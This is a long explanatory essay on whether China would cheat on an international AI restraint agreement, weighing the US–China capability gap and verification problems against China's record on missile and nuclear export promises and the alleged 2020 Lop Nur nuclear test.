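# Would China defect from an international AI agreement?

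## What the argument says and who makes it

An international agreement to limit AI would commit its members to hold back the most capable systems, for instance by capping the computation used to train each one or by pausing such training. The United States and China, where the leading developers are, have no such agreement. After a summit in late September 2026, the two governments planned a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On 20 November, President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

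American opponents of an international AI agreement often argue that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat, so the United States would restrain only itself. In the NPR broadcast *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, Kelly and Feng (2026) summarised the White House's argument that if America holds itself back, China "might promise to do something but then flake out" and use the time to pull ahead.

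### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time. They differ from other models largely in *compute*, the processing power used to train a model and run it for users. Compute can be measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for the American model Grok 4, more than a hundred times as many, but labels that estimate speculative.

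The best chips come from American companies, above all Nvidia. *Export controls* are the US rules that restrict the sale of those chips and of chipmaking tools to China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The gap in what each side can use is nearer 16 to 1, because Chinese companies also buy American chips legally, smuggle them and, most of all, rent them in data centres abroad. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the US Commerce Department had since tightened its rules on renting.

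A *restraint agreement* is one under which states limit AI development. *Defection* means failing to keep the agreement, either by cheating secretly or by leaving it to gain an advantage. A state that never joins has chosen *non-participation*, which has different consequences. *Verification* means using inspections, monitoring and data exchange to check whether another party is complying. Inspections require that party's consent, but a state can watch from outside without it, using satellites, intercepted signals and other methods that arms controllers call *national technical means*.

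### The size of the American lead

Analysts usually estimate the American lead in months, by finding the American model that performed about as well as the best Chinese model and counting how long ago it came out. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index. On that index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

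The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI modelled the chance that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It estimated the capabilities from the test results and found DeepSeek V4 level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a gap of only two months. Much of that difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 and the much newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 44% and 78% respectively on a non-public test of moving software from one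 programming language to another.

The choice of test also explains why some headlines seem to contradict each other. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave a gap of 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3%. Both figures measure differences in performance and can't be converted into months. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the American lead was "all but erased", based on tests of front-end coding, which produces what a web user sees. A week later, two government bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best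 American models reached step 28.5.

By November, America's position had improved slightly. Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch comparison that placed the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It added that tighter chip rules and a crackdown on *distillation* (training one model on another's answers) could widen the gap to nine months.

David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar" and still an adviser to Trump, also put the gap at six to nine months in June, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, and concluded that "every month counts". But a seven-month gap could take China longer than seven months to close if the United States stopped, because part of China's speed comes from following. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind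 if they had no American models and methods to draw on. It also adds about two months to the present lead, on the grounds that American companies hold their best models for longer before release. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the evidence is thin and the main input is another group's estimate of what distillation is worth, but it is easier to believe that the gap would be larger without American work to follow.

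### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. China would gain from cheating on a restraint agreement.
2. China would cheat.
3. The United States would not see the cheating in time to respond.
4. The United States would itself comply.
5. So the agreement would leave the United States worse off than no agreement.

The conclusion depends on every claim above. The argument fails if China would gain from cheating but holds back for fear of getting caught, or if American intelligence would notice the cheating within three months and the lead is seven months. The conclusion also rests on an assumption, which its proponents seldom state, about what would happen without an agreement. Someone who expects an unrestrained race to end in disaster for both countries could accept that China would cheat substantially and still prefer the treaty.

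### Why proponents expect China to cheat and America to comply

Chris McGuire gives the fullest account of Chinese motives in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. He grants that both countries would suffer if, say, terrorists used a model to build a biological weapon. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States, so a limit that froze the present ranking would deny them what they most want.

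McGuire also says that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington helped bring down the Soviet Union. China has never experienced anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which he says made American and Soviet negotiators serious. Their first substantive agreements followed nine months later. He concludes that China is "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful limits, that a deal would be "impossible to verify", and that China would probably not abide by it.

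McGuire calls China's record on arms control commitments poor but doesn't name a commitment that it broke. His pessimism applies only while China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal. He would use export controls to apply "maximum pressure" and gain a much larger American lead, which he thinks would make Beijing comply because it would fear detection by superior American AI. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that no agreement could be verified, though he may mean only that nobody could verify one today.

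Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, start from a nearly opposite view of what China wants. They argue that Beijing strongly favors AI arms control because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down, and because it "intends to cheat". They expect American companies to more or less obey a treaty because the rule of law backs it, whereas the Communist Party can make sure that nobody in China does. As evidence they cite trade agreements, saying that China has taken the benefits while using state power to resist enforcement.

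This is the main support any proponent offers for the claim that America would comply. Commentators in China do not take American compliance for granted. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes an account linked to Chinese state media as saying that Washington must first show that safety rules work on its own companies. The legal asymmetry also proves less than Dodge and Hochberg claim. A party that can order companies to ignore a rule can also order them to follow it, and quickly. The asymmetry shows that China *could* cheat without a court interfering, but whether it would depends on its interests.

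### Why they expect the cheating to go unseen

"In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," Sacks told Fox News in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. He was playing on Ronald Reagan's Cold War maxim, "trust, but verify", to argue that the Soviet comparison fails because the United States could check on Soviet weapons but cannot check on China's AI.

*AI Dialogue with China*, published in May by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that naval treaties could limit tonnage because a battleship's weight is easy to measure, but that AI has no equivalent. The number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values that training sets) is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that keeps the rules looks just like one that breaks them. Dodge and Hochberg similarly argue that the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign,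 and that an inspector would have nothing to count that distinguishes the two uses.

*No to an AI armistice with China*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns, argues that the United States might miss a Chinese violation because China broke up much of its network of human sources there, beginning about fifteen years ago. Durns also doubts that the United States would act on a violation it found, because politicians who have backed a treaty are reluctant to admit that it is failing.

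The technical objections bear mostly on attempts to limit what a model can do or what people use it for. A cap on the size of training runs would set inspectors a narrower task: finding the large stocks of chips and learning what they are doing. Dodge and Hochberg deny that even this is feasible, and they cite leaks in the existing export controls, among them a Singapore prosecution over servers with restricted Nvidia chips and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought such chips through cloud services. Yet the policy they recommend instead is stricter control of hardware, cloud access and chips "already in the wild", which would require much the same knowledge of where the chips are. If poor tracking sinks a treaty, it does their own remedy no good either. (They disclose, too, that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part of the paper that contains these passages, with their editing.)

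### Four versions of the claim

The phrase "China would cheat" covers several different predictions, and they call for different evidence.

One version of the argument is that China will not join. Sacks says China has "already rejected" slowing down. If he is right, no agreement will come into force, and the United States will lose only the time it spent negotiating. That is a reason to expect little from talks, but it is not evidence that a treaty would do harm, unless the United States binds itself first.

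Another version is that China joins and cheats in secret. The numbered premises describe this version. Whether it holds depends on verification and on the *detection lag*, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery.

China might also keep the agreement until it had caught up with or overtaken the United States, and then leave openly. Better inspections would help little in that case, because China would not be hiding its departure. The outcome would depend on how soon American companies could get back to full speed.

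Lastly, China might use the talks themselves to obtain technology, even if no treaty follows. McGuire cites the only official US–China dialogue on AI safety, in 2024, to which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 and under which civilian nuclear know-how occasionally ended up in weapons programmes. McGuire seems to think this danger is manageable, because he supports a dialogue so long as export controls stay off the agenda. The R Street Institute also favours talking, without signing anything. Sacks supported talks in May, with modest expectations, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

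These predictions are hard to reconcile. McGuire expects China to avoid limits, while Dodge and Hochberg expect it to sign eagerly, intending to break its word. Both could be right if Beijing would welcome loose commitments but refuse strict ones. In that case, Washington could learn a good deal from Beijing's response to an offer of intrusive inspections, before either side had given anything up.

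### Precedents from Germany and Japan

Proponents take their evidence that treaties fail in these ways mostly from the years between the world wars. The R Street Institute cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleship tonnage. The signatories built to the limits for about a decade. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without them, leaving the others with navies planned around restrictions that Japan no longer recognised. The institute blames the difficulty of verification and how little a country lost by defecting. But by the institute's own account, Japan withdrew formally and openly, so the difficulty of verification does little to explain the treaty's failure.

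Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German arms after the First World War. The other governments knew about the violations but did nothing because they lacked the political will to enforce the terms, a problem inspectors could not have fixed. For an example of hidden cheating, the R Street Institute cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

None of these states is China, and the cases prove only that a determined government can defeat a treaty, which few people would deny. Dodge and Hochberg apply them to China on the basis of regime type, arguing that where there is no rule of law, politics takes precedence over any restriction. That may be so, but the same cases fit other explanations, such as the particular ambitions of Germany and Japan or the timidity of the countries facing them. A list of failures also cannot show how often such agreements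 fail, and McGuire himself treats the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a real achievement between bitter rivals.

### A pause by one side and a pause by both

Much of the public debate is about a unilateral American pause, which few advocates of a pause propose. The R Street Institute warns about the consequences if the United States "volunteers" to limit its companies, and the White House reasoning that Feng described also starts with America constraining itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises this pattern in a dialogue where one speaker keeps proposing a negotiated pause with monitoring on both sides, and the other keeps replying that America must not stop alone.

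The blog supports this with quotations. The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a halt, writes that the aim is *not* for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a recent round of protests, wants AI companies to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours *pacing*, which means slowing frontier development rather than halting it, so that safeguards can keep up. The Associated Press quotes him as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer for people who already want a slowdown, josefely (2026) also says that a unilateral slowdown would not work.

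Some proposals for slowing down don't rely on a Chinese promise, so the prediction that China will cheat doesn't count against them. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down through its own regulation and probably keep its lead, because Chinese labs would have fewer American advances to follow. That argument depends on the estimate of how much China gains by following.

Against a mutual pause, the objection has to be that China would not keep its side of the bargain.

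### Four questions for China's own record

That is a claim about behaviour, and China has made enough promises, on subjects from missile exports to hacking, that its own record is better evidence than Germany's or Japan's. How much we can learn from any one episode about an AI agreement depends on four questions.

- What did China promise? A ratified treaty, a political statement and a pledge full of exceptions create different obligations, and conduct that no promise covered is not defection, however unwelcome.
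- What would cheating gain? A government that kept a promise when breaking it would have brought little has not shown that it would keep one about a technology it regards as decisive.
- Who could see it? Inspectors, satellites, foreign scientists and private companies catch different things, and some violations leave traces that nobody can hide.
- What happened once somebody saw it? China may have stopped, denied everything or carried on, and the other side may have imposed a price or, as with Germany under Versailles, looked away.

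## China's promises on missile and nuclear exports

China's exports of nuclear and missile technology are the strongest support in its record for the charge that it cheats. Beijing has promised several times since 1991 to limit these exports, and after most of those promises US agencies reported further sales, mainly to Pakistan and Iran.

### What China promised about missiles

The main international standard for missile exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which dates from 1987. It is a voluntary association of states, not a treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. Members apply a common policy (the Guidelines) to a common list of items (the Annex). The tightest restrictions cover missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km.

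China has never been a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It made its promises separately, mostly to the United States and mostly under pressure. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with officials, reconstructs how Washington got the first promise. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for exporting missile technology to Pakistan. That November Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing and offered to lift the sanctions if China accepted the MTCR's rules. The Chinese side objected to a text saying that China "will observe" the rules and held out for "intends to observe".

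Baker announced that the promise covered two new Chinese missiles, the M-9 and the M-11. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that China "may consider observing" the rules. Washington asked for the promise in writing, received a classified letter in February 1992 and lifted the sanctions. Baker told Congress that the commitment was a very substantial step. Years later he wrote in his memoirs that the softer wording seemed to allow someone in China's defence industry to cheat, and he acknowledged in interviews that the deal probably hadn't covered the M-11.

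China repeated the commitment in a joint statement with the United States in October 1994, but the two governments had still not settled what it meant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015), the State Department said in a 1996 fact sheet that China would follow both the Guidelines and the Annex. A Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted the Guidelines but not the Annex, which would leave the policy without an agreed list of the items it covered.

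China made a clearer promise on 21 November 2000. It said it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined as missiles able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. It also promised to publish missile export controls "as soon as possible", and did so in August 2002, two months before a summit with President George W. Bush. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

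### The M-11 missiles

In mid-1990, before any of these promises, US intelligence detected that China had sold Pakistan an M-11 training missile and a launcher. China denied it at first, but by May 1991 its leaders were admitting they had sold some "short-range tactical missiles". They said these fell below the MTCR's limits, because the M-11's published range was 290 km with an 800 kg payload.

The American interpretation was based on what the missile could do. A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so one that carries 800 kg for 290 km should carry 500 kg well past 300 km. Medeiros treats this as a genuine difference of interpretation, though it clearly benefited the seller.

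American officials did not determine until 2000 that Chinese entities had delivered complete M-11 missiles as well as the technology. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks sensitive exports, says that a state-owned company, China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, sold the missiles in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration waived the sanctions that should have followed in return for China's November 2000 promise.

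The determination took eight years, according to the Congressional Research Service. American intelligence had noticed the first shipment almost at once, so slow detection doesn't explain the whole delay. A State Department official told Congress in April 1991 that the government had no clear-cut evidence of a full delivery, and a formal finding would have triggered penalties against a country from which Washington wanted other things. Under an AI agreement, too, intelligence could worry analysts without being strong enough to make a president act.

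The next breach came in the first months of 2001, when a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan for its Shaheen missiles. China had just said that it would not help anyone develop such missiles, which ruled out supplying components as well as whole missiles. That September, the Bush administration sanctioned China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying missile technology to Pakistan and stopped satellite exports to China.

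### The ring magnets

China began helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme before it had promised not to. According to the Arms Control Association, it gave Pakistan the design of a 25-kiloton warhead in the mid-1980s. That was dangerous, but it broke no treaty that China had joined. China did not accede to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until March 1992. The treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from assisting a state without nuclear weapons "in any way" to acquire them.

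In 1994 and 1995, the state-owned China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation shipped 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory of A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work. The magnets stabilise centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The laboratory was not open to international inspectors. The Wisconsin Project says the identities of buyer and seller leave "no doubt" that the sale was a knowing contribution to Pakistan's nuclear effort. That is persuasive about what the company knew, but it doesn't establish who in the government approved the sale, if anyone did.

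The United States considered sanctions in 1996, and the dispute led China to make another promise. On 11 May, China said it would make only *safeguarded* nuclear transfers, meaning those inspected by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

US government reports from the following years suggest that the assistance shrank but did not completely end. The CIA director's report for the second half of 1996, after the promise, still called China the "principal supplier" to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The US arms control agency's report for 1998 mentioned "some contacts" between Chinese entities and the programme. By 2003 the CIA said only that it could not rule out continued contacts. But in March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to a China-based company over "contributions to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities", according to the Congressional Research Service's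 *China* (2026).

### Evidence that China changed its conduct

In October 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In return, President Clinton agreed to put into effect a 1985 agreement that would let American companies sell China nuclear reactors. For a time US intelligence reported that the promise appeared to be holding, but it dropped that statement from its February 2001 report. Two years later the CIA director, George Tenet, warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from the promise, pointing to the firms rather than the government. According to the Wisconsin Project, China also appears to have given Iran a blueprint for the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan despite the 1997 promise.

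China also wrote its promises into domestic rules. It issued controls on nuclear exports in September 1997, on nuclear items with civilian uses in June 1998 and on missile technology in 2002. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call the change over the 1990s "a remarkable evolution", partly because China was signing treaties it had attacked for years.

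Even critics accept much of this. The Wisconsin Project, whose testimony otherwise criticizes China, says that major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles stopped after the promises of the 1990s, though it mentions a reported sale of DF-21 missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2007, which China has not confirmed. It also says that state companies no longer supply bomb material, or the equipment to make it, without inspections. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that official US sources indicate the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers.

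Medeiros credits much of the improvement to American policy. One of his examples is the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that China sold to Iran during the Iran–Iraq war. China's foreign minister denied the sales even after an American official showed him satellite photographs of the missiles and a ship at a Chinese port, and of the same ship unloading in Iran. The United States then suspended its plans to loosen controls on high-technology exports to China, and China agreed to stop the sales. One more shipment arrived, which Chinese officials privately attributed to an old contract. After that, American officials believed China had kept its word, although it never admitted selling the missiles.

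The Chinese government lied about its past sales but still changed its behavior. It had sold mainly for money, and access to American technology was worth more to it than the sales.

Pressure worked less well on missile exports than on nuclear exports. Medeiros argues that Chinese leaders came to treat some of their promises as political commitments, which depended on good relations with Washington. When the United States sold F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992, Beijing began to link its restraint on missile exports to American restraint on arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement would be open to the same kind of bargaining, and China might loosen its compliance over a dispute unrelated to AI.

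### Private traders and Iran

As state companies withdrew, nominally private ones took over much of the trade. They dealt mostly in *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The best-known trader is Li Fangwei, also called Karl Lee, who repeatedly supplied Iran's missile programme through his companies. The Obama administration imposed sanctions over Chinese weapons exports 18 times between 2009 and the start of 2015, yet sales by Li and others continued. Some members of Congress suspected that the Chinese government was helping Li, not just failing to stop him. In 2014 the House Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to report on China's "support" for Li's sales.

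Beijing usually answered that it enforced UN sanctions but not American ones. In October 2010 the State Department said that China had promised to investigate a list of companies suspected of violating sanctions on Iran. The next day China's Foreign Ministry said the country was following "the letter" of UN resolutions and did not mention any investigations. William Burns, then a senior State Department official, told Congress that China had acted on American information in some cases and that the record was "a mixed one".

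The latest American findings are similar. The State Department said in its 2023 report on arms control compliance that it had raised a number of missile cases with Beijing in 2022 and that most remained unresolved. The 2024 and 2025 editions don't address the subject, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because another State Department report says Chinese firms and individuals were still working to supply missile programmes in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 the Treasury announced sanctions on four Chinese individuals and six China-based entities over supplies for Iran's ballistic missile programme. In April 2026 the State Department said entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment and technology.

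### Vague wording, weak control or deceit

Vague wording explains much of the early trouble. In 1989 China said it had no plans to sell "medium-range" missiles to the Middle East, and in 1990 it refused to agree on a definition of the term. It was similarly unclear whether China's promises covered the M-11 missile. Medeiros also blames American officials for telling the public that China had promised more than it had, and then treating the shortfall as a violation.

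The same explanation fits the long dispute over the power reactors that China has built at Chashma in Pakistan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group bars such projects in countries that do not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but China argued that an agreement it made with Pakistan before joining the group also covered the later reactors. The United States accepts that the agreement covers the first two reactors, but not the later ones. China built the reactors openly and they are under inspection, but it gave itself a generous exception to the group's rule.

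A limit on AI training would need to be more precise than these promises were. Even with a numerical cap, developers would be tempted to go right up to it, as the M-11's published range of just under the missile limit suggests. The agreement would also need a rule for counting a training run that a company splits into parts. But vague wording can't excuse the ring magnet exports, since the NPT bans assistance "in any way", and it is a poor excuse for the missile part exports of 2001.

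Weak control over firms is most plausible as an explanation for the private traders' sales, particularly in the early years, when China had few export laws and few people to enforce them. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency testified in 2004 that some Chinese entities had acted without the government's knowledge, which implies that the government knew what others were doing. Local enforcement has also failed in other fields, including China's ban on an ozone-destroying gas.

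China's claim not to know about the sales has become less believable over time, because sales have continued after the United States supplied the names of those involved. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not devoted the effort needed to stop the trade, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice".

Weak control also doesn't easily explain sales by state companies. In 2010 the government reportedly told its oil companies, informally, to slow their work in Iran, and one withdrew its team from a gas project. Yet in 2011 a subsidiary of a state-owned missile maker shipped North Korea heavy vehicles marked as "off-road trucks", which North Korea turned into missile launchers. A White House official called this "poor performance" in carrying out UN sanctions rather than "willful proliferation", and the United States imposed no sanctions over the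 shipment. A frontier AI project would resemble the state companies more than Li's business. It would need a very large stock of chips held by a firm the government already watches, so Beijing could not plausibly claim to have overlooked it.

The remaining explanation is deliberate deceit. The false denials about the Silkworms show that Chinese officials were willing to lie to protect a sale. Deceit is also the most natural explanation for the magnets and the 2001 shipments, though there is no proof in either case of an order from the top. Paul (2003) argues that China's main motive for arming Pakistan was to contain India, their shared rival, and that commerce and bureaucratic politics mattered much less.

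If Paul is right, China was most willing to break its word where it saw a strategic interest, and gave way more easily on Silkworm missiles, where mostly money was at stake. This is bad news for an AI agreement, because Chinese leaders regard AI as strategic too. But China also cut back its nuclear help to Pakistan after 1996, even though its rivalry with India continued, so a strategic interest did not stop it from backing down once the United States had noticed the help and put pressure on China over it.

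## China's refusal of nuclear limits and the testing allegation

China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons, so it has not broken one. It did sign a ban on nuclear tests, and in February 2026 the United States accused it of secretly breaking that ban. If the accusation is true, China cheated in the hidden way that opponents of an AI agreement fear.

### Why China refuses limits

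China's public reason for refusing limits is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimated that China had about 410 warheads and the United States about 3,700, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. China has been building quickly since. The Pentagon now estimates that China has more than 600 warheads and thinks it could pass 1,000 by 2030, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*.

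China also refuses limits because it relies on secrecy to protect its nuclear forces. It promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces must be able to survive an attack before they can respond. For decades it had few missiles and relied on its enemies not knowing where they were. Declarations and inspections would have revealed their locations to a stronger opponent. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). China's secrecy extends beyond the location of its weapons. Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said in Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026) that Washington doesn't even know whether China still has nuclear bombs for its aircraft.

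McGuire describes Chinese military writing in which arms control is a "struggle" and great powers use treaties to protect their advantages. A country that believes this and is catching up has good reason to wait before accepting limits.

The first two reasons, size and secrecy, should weaken as the arsenal grows. A force of 1,000 warheads is not tiny, and China has put many of its new missiles in three large silo fields that made front-page news in 2021. If these were Beijing's only reasons, it should be growing more willing to negotiate, but Yeaw doubts that it is. Newsday reports that he asked his audience whether China would have any incentive to accept meaningful limits once it reached parity, which he thinks could happen within four or five years.

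One way to find out which reason matters most is to offer China a shared ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the limit New START set for each side. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it puts a missile in every launcher it has, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The ceiling would therefore require China to give up almost no weapons. If Beijing refused that offer too, it would probably be objecting to the inspections.

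The need for secrecy applies less to AI than the wish to catch up does. A missile loses much of its value once an enemy knows where it is, but a data centre still works when its location is known. China might still object to inspectors near its military computing, or worry that an enemy could use a list of its data centres to choose targets.

### Talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held a rare round of arms control talks in November 2023. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It had also tied its restraint on missile exports to such sales in the 1990s. Later in 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not limit any weapons.

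New START expired on 5 February 2026. The day before, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called arms control without China "impossible" (Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). US officials met Chinese officials in Washington and then in Geneva that month. One of the US officials called the Geneva meetings "a little bit more substantive" (Arab News, *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*), but China publicly rejected a three-way treaty with the United States and Russia. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration contains no limits.

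China does accept some smaller measures. China and Russia have agreed to warn each other before launching certain missiles, and the European Council on Foreign Relations notes that China voluntarily warned the United States before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China has rejected calls to make such warnings to Washington mandatory.

Thomas DiNanno (2026), the Trump administration's under secretary of state for arms control, complained in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that China used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its own arsenal at a historic pace. China broke no promise by doing so, because it had made none. But the complaint shows how a limit can hurt the countries that accept it when a rising rival does not, and it is a good argument against the United States accepting limits on AI before China does.

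A treaty can guard against that by taking effect only once all the important states have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has such a clause, which has kept it from entering into force.

### What the test ban requires

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine ratifications are still missing. China and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to KRDO. This requirement protects each of the 44 from being bound while a rival is not, but it also lets any one of them keep the treaty from taking effect, and some have done so for thirty years.

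A signatory still has a legal duty not to act against the treaty's object and purpose, as the arms control project Deep Cuts explains. China has also declared a moratorium on testing. A secret test would therefore break a commitment, even though the treaty is not in force.

The negotiators agreed that the ban covers any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger round. Laboratories may still run "subcritical" experiments, in which the reaction dies away. The treaty's text doesn't spell out this distinction. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, point out that the line is hard to draw in practice. A device could cross it by accident, as in 1957, when an American safety test unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons.

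### The accusation and the evidence for it

DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He gave no yield for that test, but said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. He said the Chinese military had hidden its testing because it knew the tests violated China's commitments. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

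Yeaw supplied details eleven days later. At 9:18 Greenwich time on that date, a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He placed its source near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 720 km from the station. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The signal, he said, didn't fit an earthquake or a mining blast, which usually goes off in a rippling sequence.

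The American case also relies on *decoupling*, setting off a device inside a large underground cavity so that the blast pushes on air before it reaches the rock and sends out weaker shock waves. According to a 2012 US National Academies report cited by Liang, the largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in hard rock is a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton explosion would then look like one of about 6 tons if set off in salt, or 10 to 20 tons if set off in hard rock. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so the lower factors seem more relevant, although Rodgers and Bermudez describe the area as a salt lake whose geology suits decoupling.

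Decoupling is risky for a country trying to hide a test, because nobody can be sure beforehand how well a given cavity will muffle the blast. Kitov (2026) also warns in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that vaporised material may seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

### What the sensors could show

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already runs most of the treaty's planned network of 337 monitoring facilities, even though the treaty is not in force. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said on the day of the accusation that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020. He added that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

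After Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd (2026) issued a fuller statement saying that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, both "far below" the 500-tonne level. He said nobody could judge the cause with confidence from those data alone. The two positions he gave are nearly 60 km apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, but positions calculated from such faint signals can be badly wrong.

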